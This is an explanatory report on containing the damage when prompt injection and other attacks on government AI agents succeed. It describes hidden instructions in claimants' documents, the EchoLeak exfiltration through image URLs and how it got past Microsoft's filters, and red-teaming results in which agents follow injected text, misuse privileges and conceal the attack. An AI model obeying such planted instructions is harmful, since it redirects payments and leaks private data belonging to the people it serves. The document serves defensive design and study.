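# Limiting the harm when attacks on government AI systems succeed

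## How attacks on government AI systems succeed and how they cause harm

An adversarial attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an attempt to make it behave wrongly by manipulating its inputs, training data or components. Government agencies face such attacks because they now use AI to check identities, screen cargo, answer questions from the public and prepare decisions on individual cases. Most security work aims to stop attacks from succeeding, but some succeed anyway, so agencies also have to limit in advance the damage a successful attack can do.

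Before today's language models, Comiter (2019) argued in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, that attacks on AI exploit limits in how the systems learn, whereas ordinary hacking exploits mistakes in code that a programmer could correct. Comiter therefore wanted organisations to plan how to respond to attacks as well as how to defend against them, and regulators to make this compulsory wherever government uses AI.

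A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text) to handle 10,000 cases a week. All figures for the agency are illustrative. The agent reads documents that claimants send in, such as payslips and tenancy agreements, looks up their records, and drafts decisions. It can also change the bank account into which the agency pays a claimant's benefit. Each of these abilities saves staff time but would also be useful to a thief.

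### The main kinds of attack

In evasion, the longest-studied attack, the attacker alters an input so that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, puts it in the wrong one. A classifier learns from examples which patterns go with which category, and the attacker looks for a change that switches the category but leaves the input good enough for the attacker's purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes attacks on ID.me, a company that ran face recognition checks for several US state workforce agencies. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man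 later used wigs to help get fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

The 80,000 are attempts, not successes, but they give an idea of how many people will try to get past an automated check to obtain public money, and of how little equipment they need. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which attackers simply cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

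Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants examples in the data a model learns from, either to make the model worse in general or to install a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers the wrong answer whenever it appears. The well-known cases come from outside government. Around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail service to skew its spam filter, and others fed variants of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, until it misclassified that family. Suppose a government customs service retrains its cargo-screening model every month on the results of inspections. A smuggler could send dozens of clean shipments in one unusual type of packaging, wait for the model to associate that packaging with low risk, and then put the contraband in it. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in practice,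 since it takes some control over training. But outsiders can gain that control when a system keeps learning from what they send it, as Gmail, VirusTotal and the imaginary customs service do.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt. The attacker places instructions in text the model reads, to make the model follow them. The injection is direct when the attacker is also the user. For example, someone chatting with a tax authority's assistant might type that its earlier rules no longer apply and that it must confirm in writing that the authority has waived a penalty. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in a document, email or web page that the model processes for someone else. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the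 model to approve the candidate for interview. A ministry that uses AI to sift job applications would be exposed to the same attack.

At the benefits agency, an attacker could hide instructions in a payslip as white text on a white background. The attacker only has to submit a document, which every claimant can do, and needs no password or access to the agency's network. All such documents are untrusted content, meaning input that someone outside the agency could have written or altered, but the agent has to read them to do its job. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents.

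### Why a language model is a confusable deputy

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and a poorly written program passes it to the database to execute. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database cannot treat the text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 that many security professionals expect a similar fix for prompt injection and are probably wrong.

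The reason is that nothing in a language model's computation forces it to treat one part of its input as orders and another as material to work on. An application joins the agency's instructions and the claimant's document into a single prompt, which the model processes as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can put markers around the document, train the model to give priority to the agency's instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. David C grants that some of these methods make attacks harder, but they add a distinction that the underlying mechanism does not contain. Lists of forbidden phrases work especially badly because an attacker can always reword.

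The NCSC argues that prompt injection belongs to a different family of flaws, known as confused deputy problems. A confused deputy is a program that a caller tricks into using powers the caller lacks. A developer can usually fix an ordinary program by making it check whose authority is behind each request. A language model can't check this reliably, because it receives the request and the material it is working on as one text. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

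If that is right, designers have to limit the impact of an attack as well as its likelihood. They do so mainly with deterministic safeguards, which are rules that ordinary software enforces and that the model's output cannot change. By the same argument, the impact of an attack is measured by what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. At the benefits agency, the attacker could search records and use the payment screen. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where an agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

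Attacks can work because there is no boundary inside the model, but that doesn't establish how often they work. Training might in principle make successful attacks very rare, so their frequency has to be measured.

### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the competition and helped design the scenarios, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contributed to the analysis method. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded.

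In one scenario, a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox and aims to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This is a reasonable example of what an attacker might want from an office system because the harm is undramatic and closely related to the user's request.

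The organisers also required most attacks to be concealed. A software check established whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply for signs that anything was wrong. An attack had to pass both in 34 of the 41 scenarios, and in the other seven only the action counted. Concealment matters for any agency that relies on staff to catch errors, because staff mostly see the final reply. The agent's log of tool use would show more, but such logs are long, and Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can inspect them effectively.

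The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wanted, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at these low rates, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that every model failed at least once and that more capable models were not always more robust.

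Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so an agency cannot protect itself by choosing an unusual model. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The few attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers must limit what agents can do as well as train models to resist attacks.

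Attackers in the competition saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A fraudster writing to a benefits agency would have to guess at both. The organisers therefore treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn of conversation, not as a forecast of real-world rates. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

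### Whether more robust models remove the problem

The competition tested models from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. It also reports that in a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covers.

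OpenAI's models have also become more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resists 99.79% of indirect attacks per query, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for the predecessor to 8.5%. The two companies' Gray Swan figures may not be based on the same attacks, so they can't be used to rank the models. One might conclude from these results that an agency need only wait or buy the best model, and that elaborate limits on damage will soon be a waste of money.

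The trouble is that an agency does not face one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.5%, the best rate in the competition, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. If one document bundle in a thousand carried a hidden instruction, the benefits agency's agent would process ten of them a week and reach 500 in less than a year. At OpenAI's 99.79%, p is 0.21%, and the chance over 500 attempts is still about 65%.

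The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that each has the same chance of success whatever happened to the others, but real attempts are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured success rates for strong attacks on that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The difference is probably because some situations are more vulnerable than others. If an attack can work in only two thirds of situations, repeating it cannot raise the overall rate above two thirds. The 92% is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps trying the same thing in the same place.

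The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent, so 500 attempts at 0.5% give 2.5 successes on average. Dependence only changes how the successes cluster, and clustering is bad for an agency because an attacker can reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues ran successful attacks a second time on the same model, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker may therefore need hundreds of attempts for the first success but only about two for the next.

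Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, a model that was vulnerable in 2.3% of cases would still produce it about one time in twenty. The result also applies only to Anthropic's own software, with Anthropic's protections around the model. Those protections can matter more than the model. For the earlier Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's figures that attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. An agency that builds its own application around a model cannot assume that it will get the lower rate. It should also expect adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Such attacks have broken published defences that had earlier been reported to allow no successful attacks.

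Better models are worth having because a tenfold fall in p, the probability that an attack succeeds, means a tenfold fall in the expected number of successful attacks. However, better models do not change how much harm a single successful attack can cause.

### From hostile input to harm

Several steps must follow a successful injection before it causes harm, and an agency can intervene at each. The table shows these steps for an attack on the benefits agency in which a scanned letter contains an instruction to redirect other people's payments.

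| Step | At the benefits agency (illustrative) | Safeguard that acts here |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | The letter arrives with a claim, its instruction in text too faint for a person to notice | Filters and model training, which lower the attack success rate |
| Wrong output | The agent generates a command to change the bank account on another claim | Privilege separation: the part that reads untrusted content cannot itself take consequential actions |
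| Action or decision | The payment system carries out the command | Least privilege: the agent has only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. Approval gate: the change waits until a person permits it |
| Effect on people or the state | The benefit goes to the attacker and a family cannot pay its rent | Fallback: a simpler system or manual procedure takes over and keeps correct payments flowing |
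| Discovery | The family telephones, or staff notice many claims with the same new account | Monitoring, and a means of stopping the agent |
| Repair | The agency restores the account details, pays what it owes and tries to recover the money | Rollback: a return to an earlier state known to be good |

Only the first row concerns the model's resistance to attack. The later safeguards can work even when the attacker fully controls the model's output, as long as they do not depend on the model behaving correctly. For example, a payment system can reject any change to a claim other than the open one. A prompt instruction never to change another claimant's account does not provide this protection, because the attacker is already overriding the prompt.

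The size of the loss depends largely on how much time passes between the action and its discovery. The agency handles 2,000 cases each working day. If a reusable attack succeeds in one case in 200, it corrupts ten cases a day, so the total is ten if the agency notices within the day and 150 if it takes three weeks. Concealment increases the loss by lengthening this time. Data theft is different because a single search may be enough, and a rollback can't undo what the attacker has learned. Only the safeguards in the first three rows help much against data theft.

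### What is different about government

Much of this also applies to banks and insurers, but a bank's customers can move to another bank if they lose confidence in its software. Claimants did not choose the government's system and cannot take their claims elsewhere, and some of them depend on the next payment for food. Switching the agent off may hurt them too, so the agency has to have the fallback in place before an attack happens.

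Attacks on AI systems can also do harm at a larger scale. When one system handles every case, a trick that works once is likely to work on similar cases across the caseload. A forged letter that deceives one clerk damages one file, and the next clerk may see through it. A weakness can also affect several governments if they share a supplier. ID.me's face check protected the benefit systems of several states at the same time, so a method of fooling it in one state was worth trying in the others.

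Government decisions also have legal force. A refusal of benefits generally stands until the agency withdraws it or an appeal body overturns it. Meanwhile, the time limit for appealing may run out and other offices may act on the refusal. Restoring the database from a backup does not undo these effects. The agency has to find the people affected, issue new decisions and pay arrears, which takes far longer than correcting a wrong recommendation in an online shop.

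Finally, some attackers are hostile states. Comiter listed the military and law enforcement among the areas most exposed to attacks on AI, and gave the example of deceiving a drone on a reconnaissance mission. A foreign intelligence service might want to find one official's home address in the benefits agency's records, or to make payments fail in the week before an election. It doesn't need to make a profit, so it can accept thousands of failures for one success. The rates in the public competition came from volunteers who spent three weeks competing for $40,000. A state can spend far more, and if the agency uses a commercial model, the state can rent the same model and practice attacks out of the agency's sight until one works.

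## Restricting what a hijacked system can reach and do

An attacker whose injection works controls what the model writes, but can do only what the surrounding software lets the agent do. The Australian Signals Directorate and other cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) illustrate this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with an imaginary organisation that uses an agent for procurement. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record each action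 under the name of a trusted agent, so the fraud sets off no alert.

The attacker in this scenario never had to break into the payment system, because the agent already had access to it.

### Least privilege, step by step

Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs, is long established for ordinary software but rarely applied to agents. An agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Developers can list what an ordinary program needs because its job is fixed, but a language model can do many jobs, and developers are tempted to give it the access for all of them.

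The benefits agency would start by giving its agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys, instead of letting it log in as a caseworker. The payment system can then apply agent-specific rules, and investigators can tell which actions were the agent's. In the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agents from humans.

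The systems that hold the data also have to check permission at every request, not only when the agent starts up. The Five Eyes guidance describes a customer support agent that relies on permissions stored at start-up, which lets an attacker call account functions that should have required a new check. At the benefits agency, the records system would refuse any request that doesn't match the claim now open. This check has to run in the records system because an attacker who controls the agent could skip a check in the agent's own code.

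The agent's credentials should expire with the task. When the agency assigns a claim to the agent, a separate service issues a credential that works only for that claim and stops working when the case closes. A thief who copies it can access only that claim for a few minutes, whereas a permanent key would still open the whole database next month. *AGENTCAP*, a permission system for agents (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), sets even tighter limits in a banking example, where permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single payment.

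The agency also needs a list of allowed tools, with everything else refused by default. Each tool should be narrow, such as one that reads the open claim rather than one that can search for any record in the database. The list needs upkeep too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update may let a read-only connection change data, and advises blocking new functions until someone reviews them.

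Network segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them. The agent's part might connect only to the records system and the model provider. If an attacker runs code on the agent's server, the network still blocks connections to the payroll database or to unknown internet addresses.

### What permissions stop and what they let through

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested such limits using seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access) with machine-checked proofs of its security. Alhindi ran an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that sets tasks such as paying a bill and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% of the time when it could call only the functions its task needed. The model could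 still see the full list of functions, and under attack it made 2,095 calls to functions it was not allowed to use, all of which the kernel refused.

The 7% depends partly on how often the model followed the attacker, so Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The kernel still stopped 73% of attacks. This figure is more useful to an agency that wants to limit harm, because it measures how well the kernel works when the model offers no resistance. That scenario is plausible. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found that carefully crafted attacks got four models to misuse their privileges 79% of the time when the agent planned its steps in advance and 91% when it did not.

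All the attacks that got past the kernel used functions that the task needed. In about half of those that succeeded against the real model, the agent needed the function for sending money to pay the user's bill, and the attack used it to pay the attacker. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found the same weakness in a different permission system, using a simulated, fully compromised model. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 combinations of task and attack, 14 of them because the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate one.

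To stop these attacks, the software has to check the details of a call as well as its type. AGENTCAP tracks where each value came from and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this and AGENTCAP's other checks cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 33% to zero, and with the older GPT-4o from 46% to 5%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used details that the policy's author had forgotten to protect. Others aimed only to change the text of the agent's answer, which no check on tool calls can catch. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to it, so the zero result is provisional.

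An equivalent rule at the benefits agency would accept a new account number only from the claimant's own logged-in session, never from a scanned letter. That would stop the redirected payments, but a hidden instruction could still make the agent draft an unjustified refusal, because drafting is its intended task.

### Dropping privileges to those of the text's author

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agency would not let a stranger use its internal tools, so a model that reads email from strangers should not have them either. The rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista.

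Suppose the benefits agent opens a payslip that a claimant has uploaded. Under the rule, the agent may then do only what that claimant could do through the agency's website, such as view the claim or add a document. If the payslip contains a hidden instruction to search other people's records, the agent can't carry it out, and the attacker gains no more access than an ordinary login would have provided.

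However, someone other than the claimant wrote many of the documents in a claim. A landlord's letter might carry a hidden instruction to pay the tenant's benefit into the landlord's account. If the agent's privileges dropped only to the claimant's, the instruction could still work, because claimants may change the account that receives their benefit. The agent's privileges have to drop to those of the landlord, who has no right even to see the claim. They have to stay at that level while the letter remains in the model's prompt, because the text can influence every later step.

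If the agency applies the rule this strictly, an agent that has read the letter cannot finish the case. The agency must then either split the work between components with different privileges or have a person do the last step.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous together than separately. Willison (2025) calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a channel through which data can leave. An attacker can use the malicious content to instruct the system to send the private data out through the channel. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

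Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change data or communicate with the outside

The last property is broader than Willison's channel, so the rule covers unauthorised payments as well as leaks. If a task needs all three properties, the agent has to be supervised by a person or checked in some other reliable way. In Meta's example, an attacker sends a spam email instructing the user's assistant to forward the user's private messages. The attack fails if the assistant reads only email from trusted senders, has no access to real messages, or can write only to trusted recipients.

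The benefits agent has all three properties. Its job requires reading untrusted documents, and it can hardly assess a claim without seeing the claimant's data. The agency would therefore have to remove the third property by letting the agent draft decisions but not change accounts or send anything. Letters need the same care as payments, because if the agent can read other people's records, an injected instruction can make it put one person's address into a letter to another.

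Meta also lets an agent exchange one property for another during a session, provided it can't switch back. For instance, the benefits agent could look up an employer on the public internet, then permanently lose its internet connection before opening the claim.

The rule can fail when several agents work together. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a company's suppliers, and each agent satisfied the rule on its own. The agent that read email could not pay anyone, but it could pass text to the others. In 23 of 40 test runs, an instruction hidden in a supplier's email reached the coordinating agent, and in seven the coordinator changed the supplier's bank account. No money went to the attacker in these runs because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. An agency therefore has to apply the rule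 to every agent that untrusted text can reach, including agents that never open a document themselves.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can access. The attack it allowed involves all three ingredients. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports.

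The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files. The instructions make Copilot put confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

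Removing any of the three ingredients would have prevented the leak. Reddy and Gujral note that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. If the software had been unable to load anything from outside the organisation, the data could not have left. Removing Copilot's access to private data would also have worked, but it would have left Copilot with little use.

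Microsoft's software used a classifier to look for injected instructions, filtered out links to outside sites, and loaded images only from approved domains. The researchers got past all three defences. They got around the image restriction because a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request. Removing a channel is therefore much safer than filtering it.

There is no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it in May 2025. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft nevertheless rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. In June 2026 The Next Web reported on a similar flaw, SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's search that could have let an attacker steal emails and files after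 one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft says it has fully fixed SearchLeak too.

### Caps on the number and value of actions

If an agent must keep a dangerous power, the agency can still limit how often the agent uses it and how much is at stake each time. The largest possible loss is then

actions per hour × value per action × hours until someone stops the agent

Suppose the benefits agent can make 50 payment changes an hour, each worth up to $1,000, and staff take six hours to notice an attack and stop it. The agency could lose up to 50 × $1,000 × 6 = $300,000. With a cap of five changes an hour and a response within two hours, it could lose up to 5 × $1,000 × 2 = $10,000. The cap reduces the maximum loss by a factor of ten, and the faster response reduces it by a further factor of three. These figures, like the others for the agency, are illustrative.

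A cap that is too tight also delays honest claimants. If 2% of the agency's 10,000 weekly cases involve a change of account, the agency will receive about five such requests an hour over a 40-hour week. If requests arrive at random, more than five will come in during roughly four hours out of ten, and a cap of five would make some claimants wait. More than ten will come in during only one or two hours in a hundred, so a cap of ten would cause few delays, but it would raise the largest loss over two hours to $20,000.

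The limit on value per action also needs care, because a change of account diverts every later payment until someone reverses it. To enforce a $1,000 limit, the agency could pay no more than that into a new account until the claimant has confirmed the change by another route. OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to the effect, which here means in the payment system. That system should also count changes across all copies of the agent. Otherwise, twenty copies, each capped at five changes an hour, could make a hundred changes an hour. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes building such limits into the permission itself, so that it specifies the range of amounts allowed and the hours in which it is valid.

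Caps do little to prevent the theft of information, because a spy may need only one search. A limit on record searches would at most stop an attacker from copying the whole database in an afternoon. Requiring approval before the agent sends anything doesn't fully solve this because, as OpenAI points out, the agent has already read the sensitive data, which may leak by another path.

Caps also fail against patient thieves. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao observe that limits on time and rate cannot distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call that stays within them. At the benefits agency, a thief who diverts $50 at a time, five times an hour, never exceeds either cap. If nobody notices for 26 working weeks of 40 hours, the loss is 5 × $50 × 40 × 26 = $260,000, almost as much as in the attack without tight caps. In the formula, the time until someone stops the agent has grown from two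 hours to more than a thousand. An attacker can also delay genuine changes by deliberately using up the hourly allowance.

### Whether tight permissions make agents useless

People buy agents to handle situations that nobody planned for, but writing a list of permissions means planning what the agent will need to do. One might therefore object that an agent with tight permissions is just an expensive version of ordinary software.

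Experiments show that restrictions can reduce how many tasks an agent completes, though the size of the reduction varies a lot with the design. In Alhindi's tests without attacks, the restricted agent completed 58% of tasks and the unrestricted one 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant with only 37 tasks. AGENTCAP reduced GPT-5.4's success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by 7.2 percentage points. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its mandatory access rules matched an unprotected agent's task success, while an earlier design that isolates applications from one another lost up to 34% of task success.

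In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) placed a set of checks between an agent and the operating system. The checks cut attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. If the benefits agent took one legitimate action per case, staff would have to handle about 1,100 wrongly refused cases a week. That is a serious workload, but the agent would still handle almost nine in ten cases.

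The drawback should be smaller where the agency knows the task in advance. Alhindi took the permissions for each task from the benchmark's solution, and acknowledges that someone writing permissions without knowing the task would probably grant more. That applies to a general office assistant, but a benefits agency processes the same few types of claim thousands of times a week and can find out from past cases which records and tools each type needs. The objection is therefore weakest for the routine, high-volume work that much of government does.

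Few organisations have restricted their agents enough to learn what drawbacks the restrictions have. Lagonsin (2026), in *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*, reports that only 33% of organisations in a survey of 202 IT and security leaders gave agents least-privilege access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* describes another survey, in which 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Organisations with over-privileged AI had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that enforced least privilege. This doesn't show that the permissions caused the incidents, since organisations that are careful about access are probably careful in other ways. The survey covered 205 security and platform leaders, according to BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Threat*, and its sponsor,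 Teleport, sells access-control products.

Letting individual users set the permissions is unlikely to help. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people grant more access than necessary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote rules for their agent in advance with others who approved its actions one by one. Among the first 94 participants, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the approvals did. The benefits agency should therefore have its security staff set the permissions, and caseworkers should report when the agent cannot reach something it needs. The agency has to act on those reports quickly, because OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push users towards tools with less oversight. For example,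 a caseworker might paste a claimant's file into a public chatbot, where none of the agency's restrictions apply.

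## Separating the part that reads untrusted text from the part that acts

If the benefits agent loses its privileges once it has read a stranger's letter, something else has to finish processing the claim. The usual solution is privilege separation, in which one part of the system reads the text and another acts. The method comes from operating systems, which have used it for more than twenty years.

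### How privilege separation began

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied the method to OpenSSH, a program that lets people log in to a computer over a network. OpenSSH needed full control of the computer for tasks such as checking passwords, but it also had to process data from anyone who connected. One programming error in the code that handled this data could give a stranger control of the computer.

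Provos and colleagues divided the program into two processes. A child process handles the network traffic and starts with almost no rights, not even access to files. A monitor process keeps the rights and performs only a short, fixed list of actions at the child's request. It checks whether each request is allowed at the current stage of the login. For example, the child can request that the monitor sign a message with the server's secret key, but can never obtain the key. If the child makes a forbidden request, the monitor shuts down.

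After the split, about two thirds of OpenSSH's code ran without special rights. Provos and colleagues reviewed serious flaws that others had found in OpenSSH, including one in a third-party compression library, and concluded that the split would have stopped attackers from taking over the machine. A typical login took 0.777 seconds with the split, compared with 0.775 without it.

It worked so well because the child's requests are simple enough for ordinary software to check completely. A language model that reads a letter normally passes on text, which can contain another instruction. Most work on separating AI agents is about what to let through instead of free text.

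### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
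2. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The controller does so without showing the model what the email contains.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

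The privileged model handles only the names VAR1 and VAR2. If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only if the output has to be one of a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that it is.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad", partly because it makes software much more complicated and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through defeats the purpose. The solution also assumes that the user's request is safe. A caseworker who pastes a paragraph from a claimant's email into a request has given untrusted text to the privileged model.

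The design also lets an attacker choose values that the tools use. Suppose the privileged model requests the new account number from a claimant's letter, stores it as VAR3 and then calls the tool that changes the account, using VAR3. An attacker who wrote the letter can't add a step to this plan but can choose the number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow integrity from data flow security. Control flow integrity, which two separate models provide, means that untrusted content cannot change which tools run, in what order or under what conditions. Data flow security, which they do not provide, means that untrusted content cannot alter the values that go into those tools or determine those conditions.

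### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds protection for data flow. As Willison explains, it turns the user's request into a sequence of steps in a Python-like language and checks what goes in and out of each step. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a program. At this point it has seen no untrusted content.
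2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. Where the program needs something from a document, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter gives every value a label that records where the value came from and who may receive it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy that the developers wrote, and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

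Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency asks for a draft decision on the open claim. The claimant's payslip shows monthly pay of $1,400, but it also contains a hidden instruction to report the pay as $400 and change the bank account on ten other claims. The program and figures are illustrative.

| Line of the program | What happens | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| `claim = get_open_claim()` | The interpreter fetches the record | From the agency's database, for staff and the claimant only |
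| `payslip = get_document(claim, "payslip")` | The interpreter fetches the payslip but does not show it to the privileged model | From an uploaded document, untrusted |
| `pay = read_number("monthly pay", payslip)` | The quarantined model follows the hidden instruction and returns 400 | From an uploaded document, untrusted |
| `decision = apply_rules(claim, pay)` | Ordinary software calculates the award | From the database and an uploaded document, untrusted |
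| `save_draft(claim, decision)` | The policy allows drafts based on uploaded documents, so the interpreter saves the draft | None needed |

The instruction to change ten bank accounts fails because no line of the program changes an account. The quarantined model may well produce the text of such a command, but the interpreter accepts only a number at that point. The false figure of $400 still gets through because it is a number.

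The interpreter uses the labels to decide whether to block a dangerous call. If a caseworker asks the agent to make a change of account that a claimant requested by letter, the program will include a call to change the account. The interpreter blocks that call because the label shows that the account number came from a letter, not from the claimant's own logged-in session. It would also block a letter to a landlord that included the claimant's income, because the landlord is not permitted to receive that value.

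This protection works only if the software tracks the labels correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how a secret can get past CaMeL's tracking. A program sets a variable to "rich", then changes it if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, that change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The paper also presents an alternative, with computer-checked proofs that its labels cannot miss this kind of leak.

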